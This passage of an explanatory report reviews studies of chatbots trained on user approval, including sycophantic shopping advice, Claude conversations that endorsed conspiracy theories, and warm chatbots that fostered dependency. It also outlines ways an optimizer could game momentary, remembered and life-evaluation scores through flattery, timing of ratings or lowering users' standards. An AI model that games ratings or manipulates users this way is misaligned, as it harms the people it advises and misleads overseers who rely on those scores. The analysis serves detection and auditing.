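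The second rating was better because the buyers had new information. The delay alone might not have helped, since the colonoscopy patients had learned nothing new after a month and their ratings still followed the peak-end rule. Asking people to wait before rating a chatbot may change little if they never find out whether its advice was right.

Nobody in this experiment bought or watched a real television, and the outcome score measures whether shoppers got what they needed at a good price rather than pleasure. The human study also didn't include the original chatbot, so it shows that one kind of training worked better than the other but not how either compares with no extra training. Only the simulations show outcomes getting worse as the chatbot was trained longer on immediate ratings.

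Training on shopping advice also slightly changed scores on a separate test of sycophancy, in the same directions as the shopping results. The original model scored 0.685, where lower is better. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667.

### Thumbs up, with and without regret

Real users sometimes reveal what happened after they followed a chatbot's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They were studying *disempowerment*, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

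A single conversation rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers rated each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user and separately looked for signs that the potential had become real, which they call *actualized* disempowerment. For example, a conversation has the potential to distort a user's actions if he asks Claude to write a message to his ex-girlfriend and plans to send it unchanged. If he later reports that he sent it and that it didn't sound like him, that is evidence of actualized disempowerment.

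The researchers had another Claude model do the rating to protect users' privacy. On a validation set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic estimates that, in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, severe potential occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

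To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a different sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with that of the whole sample.

| What was distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
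| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Approval rates were higher than average for conversations that had the potential to disempower users. This may be because users had usually asked for what they got, typically a definite answer to a question such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" Approval was well below average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted a user's values or actions.

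That fall is partly a result of the method. The signs of distorted actions and value judgements often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and someone who has just written that is likely to click thumbs-down. The comparison therefore can't show how often people regret taking Claude's advice, or whether users who seemed happy would have been unhappy a week later. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgements in the December sample, so that row of the table may be based on few conversations.

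False beliefs were the exception. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude's answers had endorsed, then acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still expressed belief in the theories and no regret. This is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that later feedback will correct earlier approval. The shopper discovers that her television lacks 8K resolution when she plugs it in, but someone who wrongly believes that his colleagues are spying on him may never find out he is wrong, so his approval could stay high no matter how late he is asked.

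The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Anthropic also points out that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and probably click most often when a conversation is unusually good or bad. The ratings measure approval rather than pleasure, so a frightened user could well approve of an answer that confirms his fears without enjoying it.

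### Does approval data teach models to take over?

If users approve of these conversations, training on their approval might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers for training by predicting which ones people would prefer. They had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented conversations, they generated 32 replies and checked how often the highest-scoring reply supported disempowerment.

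Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set optimises for the score more strongly, as longer training would. If the preference model scored disempowering replies much higher than others, they should have become more common as the set grew, but their frequency hardly changed. This preference model therefore did not reproduce the pattern in the thumbs data, although it did not discourage disempowering replies either. OpenAI's update, by contrast, used a signal based directly on thumbs. How a developer turns approval into a score seems to matter, as well as whether it uses approval at all.

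Some of the replies that counted as disempowering look harmless. In one conversation, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television has gone off. Both replies recommend keeping it off. The first gives firm instructions, while the second gives similar advice but adds that the parent knows the child best. The preference model scored the first at 1.25 and the second at 0.56, and the researchers' grading program classified the first as supporting disempowerment.

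A parent dealing with a child's tantrum might reasonably prefer the instructions and have no cause to regret it later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high approval could reflect people's lasting wish to defer to others. They also found that their grading program sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason. A preference for definite advice is a problem only when the advice is bad or the person would rather have decided for themselves, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether either is true.

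### A month of talking to a warm chatbot

These studies looked at single conversations or single purchases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks and came closest to measuring all three scores in this report's holiday example. The researchers paid 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census for age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

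The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user, while the least friendly was cold and formal. The researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to find a list of numbers called a *steering vector*. Adding it to the model's internal activity made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. They created five versions of the chatbot by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, and randomly assigned each person one version to talk to for the whole month.

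A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override a chatbot's instructions. In the researchers' tests, asking for a different style shifted the behaviour of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

Half the participants talked about personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half debated British policy. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaged over both topics unless otherwise noted. All scales run from 0 to 100.

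| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| *After each conversation* | |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Positive mood, allowing for mood beforehand (personal topics only) | +2.5 |
| *Each week* | |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
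| *At the end of the month* | |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth made the chatbot more appealing but no more helpful. Only the mood question measures momentary liking. In the questions about engagingness and likeability, participants judged the AI, although Kirk and colleagues treat those answers as a measure of liking too. Warmth's effect on mood was about a third as large as its effect on engagingness.

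The appeal of warmth also faded. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions more.

Adaptation could explain both changes. If people expect a moderately friendly chatbot, a very friendly one pleasantly surprises them and a formal one disappoints them, and both reactions weaken as they get used to the chatbot they have. This adaptation would have been slow, because if the lead shrank by the same proportion in each conversation, it lost only about 5 percent each time, whereas the firework crowd closed half the gap every minute.

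Mood followed a similar course. The lift in mood from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per conversation. The cold versions showed a smaller decline, which could have been chance. Taken at face value, these trends imply that the warm versions' advantage fell from about 3.3 points at the start to 1.8 at the end.

Someone who ran only the first session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm chatbot later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when warmth looks most appealing. Similarly, people initially found conversations about personal topics more engaging than political ones, but that advantage had disappeared on average over the month, and they rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

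### Missing the chatbot

People grew sadder about their conversations ending even as they found the warm versions less engaging. This looks like the separation of wanting from liking that drug researchers describe. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

Sadness about an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting, though. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access to the chatbot. Students may be sad in the last week of a course they don't want to repeat.

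The question about future companionship provides better evidence. People randomly assigned to a warm version for a month had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship than those assigned to a cold one, after adjustment for their intentions beforehand. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions made no clear difference to this intention a month later.

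Kirk and colleagues also tried to observe behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would be shutting down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Payment was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time they spent saying goodbye. Forty-four percent did so, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the one-day and month-long studies. The warm versions as a group also didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because people who had talked to the coldest version said goodbye fairly often too.

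The researchers then compared how each person's liking and sadness had changed:

| Sadness about endings | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues consider the 23 percent who liked the AI less but missed it more to be at risk of dependency. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. These categories depend only on whether each person's scores went up or down, so someone whose liking fell very slightly could be in the same group as someone who had become bored and miserable. The largest group liked the AI more and also missed it more, as people might with any pastime they were coming to enjoy.

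The researchers paid people to attend, so the trial can't show how much anyone would have used the chatbot by choice. A company would probably measure engagement by counting how often people chose to come back.

### A month later, were people better off?

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, emotional health and social health. The warm versions had no discernible effect on either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

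These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects of warmth over a month. Everyone in the comparison was talking to a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one has an effect. To test that, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long participants with people who had only one conversation. People who had debated policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-conversation group, and people who had discussed their problems were about the same. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them might explain this. Within the month-long trial, where topics were randomly assigned, discussing personal problems led to slightly worse emotional health than debating policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

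None of these questionnaires is a life evaluation like the ladder. A participant could have been no less anxious but more satisfied with her life, or the reverse, and the published results wouldn't show it. The researchers also didn't compare how people in each group remembered the month as a whole. Afterwards, 93 percent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but that figure combines all the versions, and the study they were rating included being paid.

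Total felt pleasure is also unknown, because the researchers measured mood only just before and just after each conversation. If the warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points throughout twenty conversations of about seven and a half minutes each, or 150 minutes in all, they added 375 point-minutes over the month. That gain would disappear if they also lowered mood by one point for a total of just over six hours that month, perhaps because people missed the chatbot or skipped a phone call to a friend.

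Findings on AI companionship are mixed. Kirk and colleagues cite work reporting better mood and less loneliness among people who use AI for support. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomized trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no lasting benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI. Some of the same researchers worked on both trials, so the second is less independent than it might appear. Many of these results could be true together, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing their answers to a questionnaire four weeks later.

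### The dose stayed the same

People liked the moderately warm version (0.5) best, and it scored highest for engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship. They liked the warmest version less, so a developer who kept adding warmth to win approval would eventually become less successful at it, at least among new users.

The warmer versions were probably also more sycophantic. The model scored 37 percent on a sycophancy test when the researchers steered it strongly towards coldness and 89 percent when they steered it strongly towards warmth, though this range of steering was slightly wider than the one used in the trial. People may have enjoyed, or tired of, the model's agreement as well as its warmth.

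Each participant's chatbot stayed equally warm all month, so the trial is like the flat firework display. It shows that the appeal of constant warmth declines, but not what would have happened if the warmth had increased. People who use one company's chatbot for years may already be seeing it grow warmer. Kirk and colleagues had a grading program score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They estimate that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway to the level that people liked best.

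Everyone who disliked the warmest version had met it on the first day. If they disliked it because it was so much friendlier than they were used to, people who started at 0.5 and moved up gradually might have enjoyed it. Kirk and colleagues instead suggest that people are unsettled when a machine claims to have lived a life or displays too much emotion. In that case, a gradual increase might only delay the same reaction.

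## Which score could an optimizer game most cheaply?

Training the shopping chatbots on immediate ratings raised those ratings while the shoppers' outcomes got worse. An optimizer could also game the other two scores, perhaps with less effort. To game any score, it has to find a trick that works and then carry it out. Tricks are easiest to find for momentary ratings, because every attempt gets a response within seconds. They are probably easiest to carry out for remembered ratings, because a short burst of pleasure can score as highly as a long one. Life evaluations are hard to move by trial and error, but someone who controls the survey may be able to raise them without improving anyone's life.

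| Score | Cheapest ways to raise it | Cost to the person | When feedback arrives | What would expose it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary liking | Stop measuring before the aftermath, or influence the rating | A let-down or bad decision that nobody counts | Seconds to minutes | Readings after the session | Demonstrated for immediate approval, inferred for pleasure |
| Remembered rating | One strong moment and a good ending | A neglected middle, or a much shorter experience | Minutes to weeks | Readings throughout | Biases demonstrated in people, gaming by AI inferred |
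| Life evaluation | Lower the person's standards, or change what comes before the question | Settling for less | Weeks to years | Asking people to rate a fixed description of a life | Question effects demonstrated in surveys, gaming by AI inferred |

### Momentary liking

Organizers of a fireworks show can keep momentary ratings high by increasing the stimulation, but this is expensive because they have to keep adding rockets. They can also raise the score at no cost by collecting ratings only during the show, which leaves out the disappointment that follows.

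Online platforms typically test changes for one or two weeks before launch, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer of the quality measures that limited clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more items, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would probably have favoured the clickbait. The experiment measured activity, not pleasure, but a short test would mislead in the same way about any score whose benefits appear before its harms.

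An optimizer can also change the rating without changing the feeling, for example by choosing when to ask. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored a program's behaviour in real time on tasks such as bowling. They scored stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical very differently at different times. If timing matters that much, a program could raise its average by learning when people are generous. This is an inference, since the experiment showed only that the scores were inconsistent.

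Platforms that survey users question only a small fraction of them and train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so the two shared about 4 percent of their variation. A program that ranks posts by predicted answers could therefore raise the predictions a lot while barely changing the real answers.

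To catch these tricks, an auditor would keep asking people how they feel after the session, at times that the program doesn't choose.

### Remembered ratings

In the firework example, the easiest way to game the peak-end score was to fire a burst of eleven rockets after five dark minutes, which scored well above the full rising display.

This trick partly depends on the peak-end rule, which has predicted memories of sweets and meals less well than memories of pain. If people remember the average instead, the burst scores only 1.8 (11 points over six minutes) and the rising display scores 3.0. But duration neglect alone would still make a high remembered rating easy to get, because the organizers could cancel the dark minutes and put on a one-minute display, which would average 11.

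The optimizer gets only one rating per episode, so it learns more slowly than it would from minute-by-minute readings. Those readings would also make the gaming detectable, because they would show that total pleasure was low even though the rating was high.

### A scheduler that aims at peaks and endings

Someone has already built software with a peak-end score in its objective. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, describe APEMO, a scheduler for AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in several steps, or turns. APEMO looks for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting off the subject, and shifts computing effort towards the turns that should matter most in a later evaluation. It leaves the underlying language model unchanged. Its aim is to maximize the expected value of

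αQ + βR − γF − λC

Q is quality, R is a score for how likely reuse is, F is accumulated frustration and C is the cost of coordinating the work. The Greek letters are weights. Quality follows a version of the peak-end rule:

Q = wₚ × (best turn) + wₑ × (average of the last two turns)

Suppose both of these weights are ½ and a task has eight turns. An agent that scores 7 on every turn has a Q of 7. An agent that scores 2, 2, 9, 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8 has a Q of 8.5, although its turns average only 4.4. Raising one of the 2s to a 6 wouldn't change its Q.

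Shi and DiFranzo describe APEMO as repairing the worst moments, but its formula rewards the best one. The frustration term could still lead the scheduler to repair a bad turn if it has enough weight.

Shi and DiFranzo tested APEMO on three small language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the main test, which used two of these models and eight-turn tasks, APEMO scored 14.49 percent higher on quality than a simpler peak-end scheduler and used 6.28 percent more resources. The estimated probability of reuse rose by 0.06. Frustration fell slightly, but one of the two statistical tests suggested this could be chance.

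APEMO's advantage varied with the task and with what it was compared against. On two-turn tasks, the advantage was 8.48 percent, at 3.39 percent higher cost. When three programs worked together as planner, executor and critic, APEMO improved quality by 41.25 percent over the plain arrangement. It had a much smaller advantage over an arrangement that already controlled timing, and no clear advantage on reuse.

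No human rated these results, as Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge ("Human-subject validation is absent"). Software calculated the quality, frustration and reuse scores, so the tests show that a scheduler can raise a computed peak-end score, but not that anyone would remember the work more fondly. All the schedulers had the same spending limit, but APEMO spent more within it, which may explain some of its advantage.

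The tests also don't show that APEMO neglects the middle of a task. The reported gains are in "mean quality", and if that means the average over all turns, the middle may have improved too. The two-turn tasks have no middle, so checking this would take turn-by-turn scores from the longer tasks.

### A learning program that overvalued a peak

An optimizer might favour peaks even when its target is the total. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, found this in a small experiment on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program estimated the value of two ten-step paths. One gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the other steps, for a total of 16.

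Each reward counted for 95 percent as much as it would have one step earlier. The correct values were therefore

steady path: 2 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) ≈ 16.05

peak path: 10 × 0.95² + 6 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 12.81

Under some settings, the program assigned a higher value to the peak path. It made this mistake when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50 and it learned by plain stochastic gradient descent, which changes the network in proportion to each error. The parameter λ controls how the program spreads credit for a reward across earlier steps. The mistake disappeared when the researchers switched to RMSprop, which shrinks the changes when recent ones have been large.

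Veselý and colleagues explain that the reward of 10 produces a large error, and that correcting it changes parts of the network that also determine the value of other steps. RMSprop reduces this disruption.

Their training formula suggests another possible explanation. It multiplies the error at each step by a further factor of λ, so later steps count for much less. When λ is 0.3, the third step has 9 percent of the weight of the first, and the tenth has about 0.002 percent. A program that learned only from the first three steps would value the steady path at 5.7 and the peak path at 9.0, so it would make the same mistake even if it gave peaks no extra weight. This explanation is an inference, but moving the reward of 10 to the eighth step would test it. If the program does give peaks extra weight, it should still overvalue that path.

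Veselý and colleagues suggest that people's peak-end judgements may have a similar origin, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. It included no people and used only one pair of paths and a network with a single layer of 16 units. The program predicted future rewards, while the patients and film viewers recalled past feelings. The final reward of 6 also had almost no weight in training, so the result provides very little evidence about endings.

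The result gives engineers a reason to check what a program has learned even when its target is a total. It also suggests a fix that is easy to apply, since RMSprop and similar methods are already standard tools.

### Life evaluation

People set the ends of the ladder themselves, so an optimizer can raise their answers by lowering either end. The carpenter on step 7 has a life worth 70 on a range from 0 to 100. If an app persuades him that the best life he could have is worth only 87.5, he moves up to step 8, since 70 / 87.5 = 0.8. He also moves up to step 8 if weeks of disaster stories make him imagine a worst life worth −50, since (70 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.8.

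He may then stop looking for a better job or a doctor who can treat his back. But lowering expectations isn't always manipulation, since a counsellor might do the same for someone whose injury really has ruled out his old plans.

Changing the survey is even easier. Americans placed themselves lower on the ladder when interviewers had just asked about politics, so a company whose survey began with politics could raise its scores by moving those questions to the end, without changing anyone's life or standards.

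Finding subtler tricks would be slow. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a ranking system seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 / d² people, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. Blocking the internet on people's phones improved their mood by 0.33 standard deviations, which would take about 150 people per group to detect. If an app changed life evaluations by 0.01 standard deviations, each group would need about 160,000 people.

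Testing twenty versions against a comparison group would then take more than three million people. A large platform has that many users, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have access to that many people, so the noise makes it harder to audit the platform than for the platform to game the score.

Delay adds to the difficulty. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to run at scale. Their results are also hard to trace to anything a model did, because jobs, families and other influences affect people's lives too. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which earlier action contributed to a later result. They argue that when the feedback that matters is sparse and noisy, training drifts towards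 whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. A company trying to raise life evaluations could therefore end up increasing time spent in its app instead.

An auditor could check whether people's standards have changed by asking them to place the same description of a stranger's life on the ladder before and after using the app. If the carpenter also places the stranger a step higher afterward, his standards have probably fallen.

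### Longer windows

Measuring for longer is the obvious way to catch delayed harms. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. A company that stopped measuring at three weeks would have abandoned the change.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't help much if the measure is wrong. Denton and colleagues warn that when platforms moved from clicks to long-term value, they mostly measured that value by retention and continued engagement. A person can keep returning to something that damages their relationships, or that they want more than they like.

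An optimizer can also postpone the aftermath until scoring has ended. If scoring always ends after twelve minutes, the organizers can fire rockets until then, and the disappointment that follows won't be counted. A safer rule would start a new measurement period when the stimulation stops.

The right length for that period depends on how much the distant future matters. Liang and colleagues calculate how wrong a comparison can be when feedback arrives N steps after the interaction. Suppose each step is worth between −1 and +1 and counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Steps the rater hasn't seen can then change the comparison by up to 6.3 points when N is 10, but by less than 0.1 when N is 50. If each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, they can still change it by up to about 120 points when N is 50.

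No choice of date is neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events partly by whether the person later endorses it, and notes that the verdict depends on the time chosen. Someone who moves abroad might regret it after six months and be glad of it after six years.

Anderson and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by training a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but after weeks of it the user may have put off facing the truth. A predictor could penalize that pattern early. But its prediction is another proxy, and if it is as weak as the platform's survey predictions, an optimizer could raise the predicted score without helping the user.

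### Several scores at once

Using several scores prevents some tricks, because neglecting the middle of an experience lowers total felt pleasure even if the remembered rating stays the same. But it is hard to decide how much each score should count.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study a similar problem for platforms that rank content by combining clicks, likes and other behaviour. They call a behaviour *value-faithful* if people do it more for items they would value on reflection than for items they wouldn't. When nobody is manipulating the behaviours, the best weight for the user is proportional to

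value-faithfulness / variance

where variance measures the error in predicting the behaviour. Extending this to the scores here, suppose mood ratings have a faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 1, and life evaluations have a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 30. Mood gets a weight of 2 and life evaluation 0.1. Even without any gaming, the more faithful score has a twentieth of the influence because it is so noisy.

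Milli and colleagues also model gaming, but by content producers. Two producers compete for first place, and each can put effort into attracting more clicks or likes. In equilibrium both put in the same effort, so their manipulation cancels out and the user sees the same ranking as before. That result doesn't apply to a chatbot that controls the whole conversation, because it has no rival to cancel out its manipulation.

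Adding scores together also lets a high score make up for a low one. If one plan scores 9 for mood, 9 for memory and 3 for life evaluation, and another scores 6 on all three, the first wins by 21 to 18. A rule that no score may fall below 5 would exclude the first plan. Anderson and colleagues recommend combining separate goals with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

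Limits don't help against a trick that raises every score at once. Flattery might improve a person's mood, leave a pleasant memory and make them more satisfied with their life, even while they follow bad advice. At least one measure should therefore depend on something other than the person's opinion, such as whether a television they bought has the feature they needed.

### Keeping one score out of training

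A company could train on some scores and use another only as a check. Anderson and colleagues propose contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers first for evaluation and later, if the answers prove valid, for training. They acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and a threat to privacy, so they want follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little data as possible. People who volunteer may still differ from those who don't.

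The questions can be short. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, measured general well-being by asking people how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10.

If the answers were used in training, they would no longer be an independent check on the model. Once the model learned to raise them, Anderson and colleagues could not tell from a high score whether users were better off or the model had found another way to raise the score, so they would need a new check.

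A score can stop being an independent check even if it is never used in training. Suppose a company makes twenty equally good versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best follow-up score. By luck alone, that version will typically score almost two standard errors above the average. Testing it on new people would reveal the luck. But if one version had happened to learn a trick that works on the follow-up question, it would score highest again with new people. The follow-up score is more trustworthy as a check if the people choosing between versions don't see it until they have chosen.

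### Feedback after consequences

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to collect ratings after people learn what happened, and it works well against false forecasts. Even a crude simulation of the outcome helped. Shoppers' average outcome was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, but 0.12 when a small chatbot simulated the consequences of its own responses and 0.18 when a model ten times larger simulated them.

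A biased memory is a different problem, because the person already knows what happened. The men in the cold-water experiment went through both trials before choosing which to repeat, and most chose the one with more pain. A program trained on those choices would learn to add the extra half-minute of pain. Waiting longer probably wouldn't correct the bias, since it didn't for the colonoscopy patients.

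Liang and colleagues' theoretical result excludes this bias by assumption. It supposes that a person prefers experience A to experience B with probability

σ(β(R_A − R_B))

R is the sum of an experience's rewards, with later ones discounted. The positive number β is larger for people who choose more consistently, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals ½ when the two sums are equal. The longer cold-water trial has the lower sum, so the probability of choosing it should be below ½ for any β, yet most of the men chose it.

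Raters judging a program rather than their own pain may not add up rewards either. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), people learned a delivery game and then compared pairs of short clips. How far the player's decisions fell short of the best available predicted their preferences better than the points earned did. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that people who watch such clips may give extra weight to the peak and the end. Its experiments used short clips, shown side by side, partly to reduce this effect.

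A company that wants to correct ratings for the effects of memory needs a record of how people felt at the time. Suppose pupils rate an hour with a tutoring program the next day. The program could learn to raise its ratings by following 55 frustrating minutes with a five-minute game. Hindsight wouldn't correct those ratings, because the pupils would have no false belief to revise. The company could add up readings taken throughout the lesson, or show pupils a graph of the readings before asking for a rating, since graphs eliminated duration neglect in earlier experiments. Neither method would help if the program had learned to flatter pupils just before each reading.
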